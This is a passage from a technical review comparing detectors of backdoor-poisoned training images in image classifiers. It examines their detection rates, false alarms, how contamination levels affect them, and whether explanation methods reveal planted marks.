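Every older detector failed under at least one attack on each dataset, while SCR's lowest result was 98.2%. SCR missed too few images to sustain a backdoor. After the researchers removed the images it flagged and retrained, the triggers worked less than 1% of the time on average on all three datasets.

The older detectors perform unevenly, which their averages don't show. Confusion Training found none of the poisoned images in six tests and at least 77% in the other 24. FLARE found at least 88% in some tests and at most 7% in the rest. An auditor who uses either detector on one dataset with one unknown attack would therefore find most of the poisoned images or almost none of them, so an average of 80% doesn't mean that a detector usually misses one in five.

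SCAn's failures all occurred at the first step, identifying which class contains poison. In the 17 of 30 tests where it picked the right class, it found between 90% and 100% of the poisoned images. It missed the class in the other 13, and the averages count these tests as 0%.

The ranking of two detectors on the same trigger can also reverse between datasets. AGPD found 71% of the patched images on CIFAR-10 but under 2% on CIFAR-100, whereas FLARE found 7% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on CIFAR-100. The poisoning rate also differed, so we can't tell from these two tests whether the dataset or the amount of poison made the difference.

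### Limits of the comparison

Yang and colleagues ran the competing detectors as well as their own. Researchers tend to know best how to set up their own method, so the other detectors might have done better if their developers had run them. But SPECTRE's 86% on CIFAR-10 is probably too high, because Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images.

The researchers kept only attacks whose trigger worked more than 80% of the time, so the published rates apply to triggers that the network has learned well. A weaker backdoor does less harm but may be harder to find. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, Spectral Signatures missed the most poisoned images with the least successful backdoor.

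All 30 tests had a single target class, as SCR assumes. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) also tested attacks that relabel poisoned images of every class as the next class in the list, so that every class is a target. On CIFAR-10, FLARE found at least 95% of the poisoned images in all seven of these attacks. Activation Clustering found almost none, and Confusion Training found no more than 16%. SCR would probably do badly on these attacks because it needs most classes to be clean. FLARE might well have come first with a different selection of attacks.

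Most of these detectors look for a separation between poisoned and clean images, which attackers can suppress by designing the poisoning to evade them. In Yang and colleagues' test of one such attack on CIFAR-10, Confusion Training found none of the poisoned images, FLARE found 1% and Beatrix found 41%. SPECTRE found 83%, AGPD 97% and SCR 98.6%.

### Why the original papers report higher rates

Developers often test their detectors at higher poisoning rates than later researchers use. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports this for detectors that judge a whole model. Detection rates in its main tests look low because it used a low poisoning rate, while the original papers on those detectors used much higher ones.

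Yuan and colleagues found that SCAn, a detector that evaluates images, caught 96% of patched images on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. But in Yang and colleagues' test at 1%, it failed to identify the target class.

The poisoning rate explains only part of the disagreement about FLARE. Hou and colleagues report that FLARE found 100% of patched images at a poisoning rate of 10% and nearly 100% at every rate they tried down to 2%. They did not test 1%, where Yang and colleagues report that it found 7%. But the two papers also conflict at a rate both cover. Under an attack that gives each image its own faint pattern, Hou and colleagues report that FLARE found nearly 100% of poisoned images at all rates from 2% to 10%, while Yang and colleagues report 0.9% at 5%. Both groups used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18.

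The way FLARE chooses which images to flag could produce such a large difference. It takes the most unusual value from every channel in every layer and uses these values to split the dataset into two clusters. It then measures how far the required density of points can rise before each cluster breaks up, and treats the more stable cluster as poisoned. If a group of clean images is more stable, FLARE flags that group and misses the poisoned images.

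This may have happened with the patch at 1%. The published rates imply that FLARE flagged, on average, about 35 of the 500 poisoned images and about 99 clean ones. The split also depends on the settings. When Hou and colleagues raised one threshold from 0.03 to 0.04, FLARE began to flag a third of the clean images under one attack. Neither paper establishes why the results differ.

Two papers report similar results for AGPD on the attacks they both tested. Across all attacks, Yuan and colleagues report that AGPD found an average of 96.7% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, against 71.2% in Yang and colleagues' comparison. For the seven attacks in both papers, the averages are 96.7% and 94.1%, even though most of Yang and colleagues' poisoning rates were lower. The overall gap comes mainly from three clean-label attacks that only Yang and colleagues tested, where AGPD found no poisoned images.

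On Tiny ImageNet, however, the papers conflict. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the dataset, AGPD found at least 99.8% of the poisoned images under each of eight attacks. Yang and colleagues reported that it found none in three of nine tests, all three with 1% of the dataset poisoned.

The number of poisoned images a detector misses also depends on the network architecture. When Yuan and colleagues repeated their tests with a second architecture, VGG19, SCAn found none of the poisoned images from the warping attack on CIFAR-10. It had found 87% of them with the first network.

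Yuan and colleagues had a similar experience with ASSET, a detector that uses the training loss. With the network they first used, it found only 3% of the patched images, far fewer than its developers had reported. With the recommended ResNet-18, a closely related network, it found 91%. An auditor who used the first network would have had no warning that ASSET was not working.

### Combining two detectors

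The detectors often fail under different attacks, so an auditor could run more than one. In Yang and colleagues' 30 tests, Confusion Training found at least 80% of the poisoned images in 23 tests and AGPD did so in 18, while at least one of the two did so in 28. But an auditor who runs both has to deal with the false alarms of both.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, combined the two methods from 2018 into one score. Spectral Signatures supplies a percentile ŝ between 0 and 1, which expresses how an image's outlier score ranks within its class. Activation Clustering supplies a flag f. It is 1 if the image belongs to the smaller cluster of its class and this cluster holds at most 35% of the class, and 0 otherwise. The combined score is

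g = ½ ŝ + ½ f

The 35% limit is a version of Chen and colleagues' cluster-size test.

Tamang tested the score on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 small chest X-rays for training, labelled as pneumonia or normal. The attack placed a white 3-by-3-pixel square near the corner of images from outside the target class and relabelled them as that class. Tamang trained five small networks for each dataset and poisoning rate, and the table gives the averages.

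| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Trigger worked | Poison found by clustering | Spectral AUC | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

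On the X-rays, Spectral Signatures seems to get worse as the amount of poison increases, but the percentiles cause most of this decline. Every class has the same share of images with high percentiles, so clean images from the other class compete with the poisoned ones. Even if every poisoned image outranked every clean image of its own class, the AUC could reach only about

1 − w · c / 2

where c is the contamination of the target class and w is the share of all clean images that belong to other classes. For the three poisoning rates this gives 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900, almost exactly what Tamang measured. Spectral Signatures therefore ranked the images within the target class nearly perfectly, and the clustering flag helped mainly by indicating which class to look in.

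Tamang also tried a stricter rule, which flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top tenth of its class. In one run on the X-rays at 5% poisoning, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms. The stricter rule found 145, or 61.7%. It could not have found more, because the top tenth of the target class contained only about 145 images.

On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, the combined score's ranking was close to random, with an AUC of 0.545. The trigger worked 97.2% of the time, but clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs. This made f zero for every image, so the combined score ranked the images exactly as the spectral percentile does.

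### When half of a class is poisoned

The contamination of the target class can explain why clustering stayed silent. Let p be the poisoning rate and q the target class's share of the dataset before the attack. If the attacker relabels images from other classes, the target class grows to a share of q + p, of which p is poison. Its contamination is therefore

p / (q + p)

On CIFAR-10, q is 10%, so a poisoning rate of 10% gives a contamination of 0.10/0.20, or 50%. The class then contains 5,000 genuine and 5,000 poisoned images. If 2-means separates them perfectly, each cluster holds half of the class, neither is under the 35% limit, and the rule flags nothing. On the X-rays, q is about 26%, so the same poisoning rate gives a contamination of 28%. Clustering found 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned X-rays in every run.

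The next table applies the formula to datasets in which all classes are equally large, such as CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

| Poisoning rate | 10 classes | 100 classes | 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 17% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 67% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 95% |

If clustering separates poisoned from genuine images perfectly, a rule that flags the smaller cluster when it holds up to 35% of a class's images finds the poison in classes that are up to 35% poisoned. It flags nothing in classes that are between 35% and 65% poisoned. Above 65%, the genuine images form the smaller cluster, so the rule flags them and passes the poisoned images as clean. In a dataset with 100 classes, a poisoning rate of 5% is enough to push a class above 65%.

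A detector with a clean reference set doesn't have to assume that most of a class is genuine, so it can find poisoned images even when they are the majority. On CIFAR-100 at 5% poisoning, patched images made up roughly five sixths of the class, and SCR found 99.4% of them.

Tamang didn't check whether 2-means had separated the two groups before the rule discarded the result. Tamang also doesn't explain why Spectral Signatures, which has no 35% limit, failed.

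The scoring formula of Spectral Signatures suggests an explanation. At a contamination of c, a typical poisoned image scores ((1 − c)/c)² times as high as a typical genuine one. This ratio is about 100 at 9% contamination, but it falls to 4 at 33% and to 1 at 50%, where one would expect an AUC near 0.5. Tamang did not test this explanation.

Yuan and colleagues' tests of Activation Clustering also suggest that contamination affects how many poisoned images are missed. In each of their ten single-target attacks on CIFAR-10, half of the target class was poisoned, and the method found none of the poisoned images. They suspected that the high poisoning rate was the cause. In five other attacks, they divided the poison among five target classes, which gave each class a contamination of about 17% by the formula. Activation Clustering found 87% of the poisoned images in these attacks on average.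 It also found almost none of the poisoned images when the poisoning rate was only 0.5%.

When about half of a class's images are poisoned, the outcome seems to depend on small differences between attacks or implementations, which could determine which cluster counts as the smaller one. Hou and colleagues report that, at the same 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering found 99.5% of images with a patch and 0% of images with an overlaid pattern.

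### Poisoned images with true labels

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images already belong to the target class, so the class does not grow and its contamination is p/q. Four of Yang and colleagues' twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 were clean-label. Contamination was 10% in three of them and 50% in the fourth. The table shows the average true positive rates on CIFAR-10 for each type of label.

| Detector | False labels, 8 attacks | True labels, 4 attacks |
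|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Confusion Training | 71.6% | 97.6% |
| Beatrix | 73.8% | 95.9% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 79.6% | 90.3% |
| SPECTRE | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| FLARE | 37.2% | 49.3% |
| PSBD | 97.0% | 28.2% |
| AGPD | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| SCAn | 47.8% | 24.4% |

Clean-label poison is harder for some detectors to find and easier for others. PSBD and AGPD come closest to SCR on falsely labelled images but miss about three quarters of the correctly labelled ones. Confusion Training and Beatrix do better on correctly labelled images than on falsely labelled ones. With only four attacks, a single result can move an average by up to 25 percentage points, so the exact ranking of the detectors is unreliable. Even so, an auditor who suspects clean-label poisoning should not choose a detector by its overall average.

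AGPD may have this weakness because Yuan and colleagues based it on the idea that a poisoned image looks very different from genuine images of the target class, so the network has to move its features in a different direction to reach the same answer. This is true of a stop sign with a sticker on it but not of a real speed-limit sign with a faint pattern.

Yuan and colleagues argue that clean-label triggers disturb the directions too, and AGPD found at least 99.8% of the poisoned images in both clean-label attacks they tested with their main network. One of these was the wave-pattern attack of Barni, Kallas and Tondi, and Yang and colleagues report that AGPD found 100% of the poisoned images in that attack. But it found none in the other three clean-label attacks that Yang and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10.

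The attack that uses an attribute of the image content as its trigger was especially hard to detect. On CIFAR-10, FLARE and AGPD found none of its poisoned images, PSBD found 0.2%, and Confusion Training found all of them. On Tiny ImageNet, where half of the target class was poisoned, Confusion Training found none, AGPD found 97% and SCR found 100%. The attribute attack was also the only clean-label attack in the comparison on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so the averages for those datasets mostly reflect poisoned images with false labels.

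Another group's detection rates vary just as much between clean-label attacks. *RPP* (2026) reports that under the wave-pattern attack, Confusion Training found 92% of the poisoned images, Activation Clustering 79% and Spectral Signatures 61%. Under Narcissus, another clean-label attack, the same detectors found 22%, 9% and 12%. ASSET found 92% of the Narcissus images, so the poison did leave a detectable trace.

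Some poisoned images have correct labels and no trigger, and are meant to change the classifier's answer for particular images. *SAGE* (2026) describes a detector for this kind of poison that starts from verified examples. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, it found an average of 126 of 250 poisoned images, while two earlier methods, Deep k-NN and EPIC, found 78 and 87.

Another difficulty arises if every image of a class carries the mark. Hou and colleagues say they set the poisoning rate to 10% for all attacks, including a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Each class makes up 10% of that dataset, so the whole target class would have been poisoned. The classifier's accuracy on clean images was 84.2%, compared with 94.2% without an attack, which is consistent with it no longer recognising unmarked images of one class.

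Activation Clustering and Confusion Training found none of the poisoned images in this test. Activation Clustering had the same problem here as with the watermarked sixes in MNIST. FLARE found all the poisoned images, probably because it compares images across the whole dataset.

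## How many clean images and clean classes are flagged

A detector that flagged every image would miss no poison, so a low miss rate is useful only if the false positive rate is also low. Activation Clustering is prone to false alarms because, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, 2-means splits clean classes too. Chen and colleagues had three tests for telling clean classes from poisoned ones. They also tried comparing how well one cluster and two clusters fit each class, with little success.

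### Clean classes that look divided

Suppose a class of 5,000 truck pictures includes 1,200 fire engines. If 2-means separates them from the other trucks, the smaller cluster holds 24% of the class. A rule that flags clusters holding up to 35% of the class would then flag every fire engine.

Near-duplicates can have the same effect. If 600 pictures show almost the same truck from the same angle, their features nearly coincide, and each can have a silhouette score of about 0.95. Even if the other 4,400 pictures score only 0.1, the class average is about 0.2, above the highest threshold Chen and colleagues suggested.

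The reclassification test would probably mark the fire engines as clean, since a network trained without them would still classify most of them as trucks. It could wrongly flag pick-up trucks, which the new network might classify as cars.

Clean classes can have much higher silhouette scores than the maximum of 0.11 that Chen and colleagues measured on digits. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports results for six wide ResNet classifiers trained on clean data. The highest-scoring class in each had a silhouette score between 0.35 and 0.51, so a threshold of 0.15 would have produced at least one false alarm for every classifier. The silhouette test also missed more than half of the attacks on this architecture. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also produced more false alarms.

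*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes a similar overlap for networks trained on clean data. Many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that also contained images with a trigger.

### Control runs without poison

Tamang measured false alarms by running Activation Clustering, with the 35% limit, on unpoisoned data. The method flagged none of the 4,708 chest X-rays in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, it flagged nothing in three runs, but 1,731 of the 50,000 images (3.46%) in a fourth and 1,499 (3.00%) in a fifth. The runs differed only in their random seed. Tamang doesn't know the cause but suggests, without having tested it, that some networks may separate near-duplicates or visual subclasses.

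A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so the 35% limit allows a flagged cluster of up to 1,750. Each count could therefore come from a single class, with 34.6% of its images in the smaller cluster in one run and 30.0% in the other. If so, 20 more images in the cluster from the run with 1,731 false alarms would have put it over the limit and reduced that run's false alarms to zero. Small differences between training runs could then decide whether the rule flags a clean class. However, the totals could also come from several smaller clusters in different classes.

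Tamang's stricter rule, which also requires a high spectral score, still flagged some clean images in the same two runs, where the dataset contained no poisoned images. It flagged no clean images in ten runs with 1% or 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. This difference may be chance, but a false positive rate measured on poisoned datasets doesn't necessarily apply to clean ones.

An auditor could train several networks and ignore any image that only a minority of them flag. On Tamang's clean data, a majority vote over the five runs would have removed every false alarm. It would probably still have flagged most of the poisoned images at the two lower poisoning rates, where clustering found more than 90% of them on average.

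Guo and colleagues also tested their method, CCA-UD, on clean and poisoned datasets separately. They set its threshold to flag about 5% of a clean validation set. It flagged 5.1% of clean MNIST images, or about 3,000 of 60,000, and about 8% of clean traffic sign images. The rates for clean classes in poisoned datasets were about the same. The number of false alarms is therefore fairly predictable, but an auditor can't conclude from a few thousand flagged images that somebody attacked the dataset.

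The same calibration did not work for Activation Clustering. On digits with a small patch, the method flagged no clean images in the poisoned class, but it found only 40% of the poisoned images at 10% contamination and none at 36%. Guo and colleagues could not find a threshold that worked for all levels of contamination.

### What class screening prevents

Yang and colleagues also ran SCR without its class screening. The table gives the average false positive rates over all attacks for both versions.

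| Dataset | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96% | 47.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.43% | 56.22% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.23% | 63.03% |

The true positive rate barely changed. Without screening, SCR would therefore find the same poison but discard about half of the clean data.

These rates are surprisingly high for a cut-off that only 1% of clean images should exceed, but a rough calculation shows how much fitting the direction u to the inspected images can raise their scores. Suppose the residuals of a clean class are pure noise, with 8,000 features that each have a variance of 1, and SCR takes the average of 2,000 of these residuals as the direction u. Each of the 2,000 images has contributed to u, so its score along u is higher by about

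√(8,000 / 2,000) = 2

standard deviations. The reference images did not contribute, so their scores stay around zero. With a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations, about 31% of the 2,000 images would exceed it, compared with under 1% of images that had no influence on u. SCR's fitting procedure also gives more weight to images that already lean the same way, which raises their scores further.

With screening, SCR flagged nothing in the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets, which have 310 classes in total. But some clean classes apparently passed the screening in the poisoned versions. Each class of Tiny ImageNet makes up 0.5% of the dataset, and under the TaCT attack SCR flagged 0.56% of all clean images. Flagging every clean image in the target class would not reach that rate, so SCR must have flagged images in at least one other class in some runs.

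### False positive rates of nine detectors

Yang and colleagues also measured false-positive rates for the eight other detectors in their comparison. The table shows the average rate for each dataset and the highest rate in any of the 30 tests, as percentages.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Highest in one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCR | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.9 |
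| Confusion Training | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| SPECTRE | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 32.9 |
| Beatrix | 3.9 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 51.5 |
| AGPD | 4.1 | 0.2 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| FLARE | 10.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 49.7 |
| PSBD | 19.9 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 26.4 |

SCAn's rates of zero cover only the 17 tests in which it identified the target class. Yang and colleagues give no rate for the other 13. If SCAn flagged a clean class in any of those tests, every image it flagged in that class was a false alarm.

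SPECTRE's maximum of 32.9% is probably a misprint for 3.29%. In the other 29 tests, SPECTRE flagged almost exactly as many images as the attacker had poisoned, because Yang and colleagues had given it that number. A rate of 3.29% would fit this pattern, but 32.9% would mean that it flagged more than 15,000 clean images. With the lower figure, SPECTRE's average on CIFAR-10 falls from 3.1% to 0.6%. An auditor who didn't know the number of poisoned images might not get such a low rate.

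Some averages combine very uneven results. On Tiny ImageNet, AGPD flagged between 33% and 37% of clean images in four tests and less than 0.3% in the other five. FLARE's highest rate came from a test in which it flagged half of the clean images but under 1% of the poisoned ones.

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) covers six attacks. Across these, Spectral Signatures, which removes a fixed quota of images from every class, removed between 17.8% and 25.4% of the clean images. SPECTRE applied a similar quota to only one class and removed at most 0.3% of the clean images, but it found no poisoned images in five of the six attacks.

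### Unequal classes and a calibrated limit

The classes in these benchmarks are the same size, but classes in real datasets often are not. *RPP* reports tests on a version of CIFAR-10 in which one class was twice as large as each of the others. Over ten attacks, Activation Clustering flagged an average of 18% of the clean images and 37% of the poisoned ones. In one attack, it flagged 50% of the clean images but only 24% of the poisoned ones. When the largest class was 100 times the size of the others, it flagged an average of 2% of the clean images, but only 15% of the poisoned ones.

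The same paper proposes a detector with a false positive rate that the auditor can limit in advance. The detector adds random noise to an image several times and measures how far the predicted class probabilities move. A trigger usually still works under noise, so the probabilities should move less for poisoned images than for clean ones. The auditor also scores n clean images and picks a threshold that about a share α of them fall below. The false positive rate should then be at most

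α + 1/(n + 1)

With α at 5% and 100 clean images, the limit on the false positive rate is about 6%. But in the ten attacks with one double-sized class, the measured rate exceeded 6% in seven and reached 24.7% in one.

The limit is reliable only if the network's predictions are about as stable for clean training images as for the 100 calibration images. The network was presumably not trained on the calibration images, and predictions are often more stable for images used in training. Some clean training images could therefore look as stable as poisoned ones. An auditor should check such a limit on clean data used in the same training.

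### From rates to precision

Precision follows from the poisoning rate p, the true positive rate TPR and the false positive rate FPR:

precision = TPR · p / (TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p))

The table applies this to Yang and colleagues' test with a small patch on CIFAR-10, where 500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. It leaves out SCAn, which did not identify the target class.

| Detector | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged | Precision |
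|---|---|---|---|
| AGPD | 354 | About 0 | Nearly 100% |
| SPECTRE | 474 | 25 | 95% |
| SCR | 491 | 505 | 49% |
| FLARE | 35 | 99 | 26% |
| Confusion Training | 476 | 1,980 | 19% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 483 | 2,480 | 16% |
| Beatrix | 312 | 1,940 | 14% |
| PSBD | 500 | 5,598 | 8% |

PSBD found every poisoned image, but an inspector would have to look through about 12 flagged images to find each poisoned one. SCR missed nine poisoned images but flagged about a tenth as many clean images as PSBD. SCR's result is much more useful to someone who plans to check the flagged images by hand.

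By the same calculation, SCR's precision was about 22% for the CIFAR-10 attack designed to evade detection and about 99% for the warping attack on Tiny ImageNet.

The false positive rate for the whole dataset also doesn't show which classes the wrongly flagged images came from. In the patch test, SCR wrongly flagged 505 images, or 1.02% of all clean images. If only the target class passed the screening, all 505 came from its 5,000 clean images, so SCR flagged about 10% of the clean images in that class.

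This difference grows with the number of classes. If all false alarms fell in the target class, SCR flagged on average about 20% of that class's clean images on CIFAR-10 and 43% on CIFAR-100. The same calculation gives about half for Tiny ImageNet, although some of those false alarms must lie in other classes. An auditor can therefore lose a large part of one class even when the overall rate is 0.23%.

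### What it costs to remove clean images

Yang and colleagues removed the images that SCR flagged and trained new networks on the rest. For comparison, they also trained networks on the original clean data and on the poisoned data with exactly the poisoned images removed. The table gives the average accuracy on clean test images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, all classes | CIFAR-10, target class | CIFAR-100, all classes | CIFAR-100, target class | Tiny ImageNet, all classes | Tiny ImageNet, target class |
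|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clean data | 94.97% | 92.80% | 74.54% | 87.00% | 62.96% | 82.00% |
| Only poison removed | 94.87% | 95.26% | 74.62% | 89.89% | 62.98% | 88.22% |
| SCR's flagged images removed | 94.61% | 92.95% | 74.75% | 86.33% | 63.11% | 85.78% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. In the target class, accuracy was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower after removing the images SCR flagged than after removing only the poison. This second comparison better measures the harm from false alarms, because nearly all the poison is gone in both cases.

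Compared with the original clean data, SCR does not seem to have lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it seems to have raised it on Tiny ImageNet. But Tiny ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so one image changes a network's accuracy on that class by two points. A gain of a few points over one clean network may be chance.

A class's average accuracy can also hide a drop on some of its images. SCR flags images whose residuals share a direction, so the clean images it removes may have something in common, such as an unusual breed or viewpoint. Yang and colleagues didn't report whether accuracy fell more for images that resembled the removed ones.

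False alarms do much more harm if the auditor uses the flagged images for unlearning, which is further training that pushes the network away from those images' labels. Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024), in *LFPD*, tested this with six detectors on CIFAR-10, using three attacks designed to mix the features of poisoned and clean images, each with 0.3% of the data poisoned. They chose each detector's threshold knowing which images were poisoned, so an auditor would probably do worse.

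The PIPD detector repeatedly isolates images that the network seems to learn unusually easily. It flagged between 59% and 99% of the clean images. After unlearning, accuracy fell from about 93% to 37%, 25% and 0.9% in the three attacks. An accuracy of 0.9% is far below the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because unlearning had taught the network to avoid the correct answers.

The more clean images Confusion Training flagged, the lower the model's accuracy was after unlearning. Under TaCT, it flagged no clean images, and accuracy was 92%. Under the two other attacks, it flagged 28% and 59% of the clean images, and accuracy fell to 79% and 47%. LFPD, the detector the paper proposes, flagged at most 0.3% of clean images, and accuracy stayed above 91%.

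### When most datasets are clean

If an auditor screens many datasets, most of them will probably be clean. The share of clean datasets that cause an alarm therefore largely determines whether an alarm is good evidence of a trigger.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 datasets are poisoned and a detector flags all ten. If it also flags two in five clean datasets, as clustering did in Tamang's runs on CIFAR-10, the auditor gets 396 false alarms, and only 2.5% of all alarms are correct. If the false alarm rate is 1%, there are about ten false alarms, and about half of all alarms are correct. Each false alarm requires an inspection and may lead the auditor to reject an honest supplier.

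A false alarm is more likely in a dataset with many classes. Tang and colleagues found that SCAn flagged 0.15% of clean classes on traffic signs. If each clean class has a 0.15% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, SCAn would raise at least one false alarm in about 6% of clean datasets with 43 classes and about 78% of those with 1,000 classes.

The published control runs are too few to establish a low false alarm rate for whole datasets. SCR raised no false alarms on its three clean datasets, but a detector that raised a false alarm on 63% of clean datasets would have about a 5% chance of the same result. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 different clean datasets without a false alarm.

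## Whether an inspector finds a mark nobody told them to look for

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a particular logo can test this by pasting the logo onto pictures from other classes, which doesn't require a relevance map. Relevance maps and concept graphs are most useful earlier, when the auditor doesn't yet know which mark to test.

Yet most demonstrations of these methods start from a mark the researchers already know about, often because they planted it. In Achtibat and colleagues' user study, for example, the question directed participants to the black border. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a source tag that nobody had planted, but such discoveries don't show how many other marks went unnoticed.

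### Planted marks in X-rays and dog pictures

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured confirmation and discovery separately. They used hand X-rays from five stages of bone age, knee X-rays from five grades of arthritis, and pictures of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they marked the images of one class with a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

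They then used the pasting test to find out what each network had learned. They counted a network as reliant on a mark if adding that mark moved more than 85% of other images into the marked class, and as normal if none of the three marks did this for more than 10% of images in any class.

The study covered three kinds of explanation:

- Relevance maps from four methods based on gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the output.
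- TCAV, which trains a linear classifier to find the direction of a named concept and measures how often a shift along it raises a class's score.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on the network's loss for a given test image.

### Relevance maps for known and unknown marks

Adebayo and colleagues compared relevance maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. They treated values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of SSIM values across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

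| Measure | Maps compared | Better if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mark | Reliant network's map of a marked image, and an ideal map that highlights only the mark | High | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Reliant and normal networks' maps of an unmarked image | Low | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| False alarm | Reliant and normal networks' maps of a marked image | Low | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

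The maps highlighted the tag but not the blur, although the networks relied on both. An inspector who correctly guessed that the blur mattered could not have confirmed it from these maps.

The second measure represents an inspector who doesn't know the mark and sees only images without it. If the two networks' maps look alike, the inspector has no reason to worry. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown tag, but three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their scale, so the maps did differ. The conclusion may still be right, because two normal networks trained from different starting points could also produce different maps, and an inspector could not tell that difference from a warning. None of the measures compares two normal networks, so the figures don't show whether the conclusion is right.

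The false alarms are easier to interpret. For dog pictures with a tag, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal networks' maps with the ideal map. With the simplest gradient method, the similarity was 0.76 for networks that ignored the tag and 0.71 for networks that relied on it. A bright patch over the tag therefore did not show whether the network used it. The watermark on Anders and colleagues' garbage trucks was similar.

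### Concepts and influential training images

For the hand X-rays, the researchers gave TCAV six anatomical concepts that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When they added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected that the network relied on it. TCAV did not detect reliance on the blur, even when they tested for it. With only the anatomical concepts, the scores of networks that relied on a mark were statistically indistinguishable from those of normal networks. The scores therefore give an inspector no sign that the list of concepts omits a mark. However, TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the relevance maps.

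Adebayo and colleagues also considered ACE, an earlier method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and clustering them. The segmentation algorithms isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur. Kowal and colleagues' concept graphs also start from segments, but their method might do better because it uses the network's own features to draw the segments.

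Influence functions worked if the inspector chose a test image that contained the mark, because the highest-ranked training images then tended to contain it too. But the inspector again has to know which image to choose. A common quality check measures the share of the highest-ranked images that belong to the test image's own class. This share rose when the network relied on a mark, so the check was misleading.

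### Two hundred people judge a classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious features. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning |
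|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (a relevance map) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group given both a warning and TCAV rejected the reliant network, with a median below 3. No group without a warning rejected it, whichever explanation participants saw.

The explanations did help somewhat, however. Among participants without a warning, the reliant network's median rating was 3 with any explanation and 4 with predictions alone, and the researchers report these differences as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal network's median rating stayed at 4. These two explanations seem to have made people more hesitant about the reliant network specifically, but not enough to stop its deployment. A rating also doesn't show whether a participant had identified the mark, which an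 auditor would need to do before removing it.

### A trained classifier in place of the inspector

In a direct reply, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their test of the known-mark measure, maps made of noise scored 0.965, while perfect maps scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two images of random noise, so the values seem to depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

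Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to decide whether an explanation came from a reliant or a normal network. The classifier's accuracy measures how much information the explanation contains about which kind of network produced it, and 50% means none. For each mark, they trained 100 networks of each kind, using explanations from 70 to train the classifier and from the other 30 to test it. The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the marks were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture.

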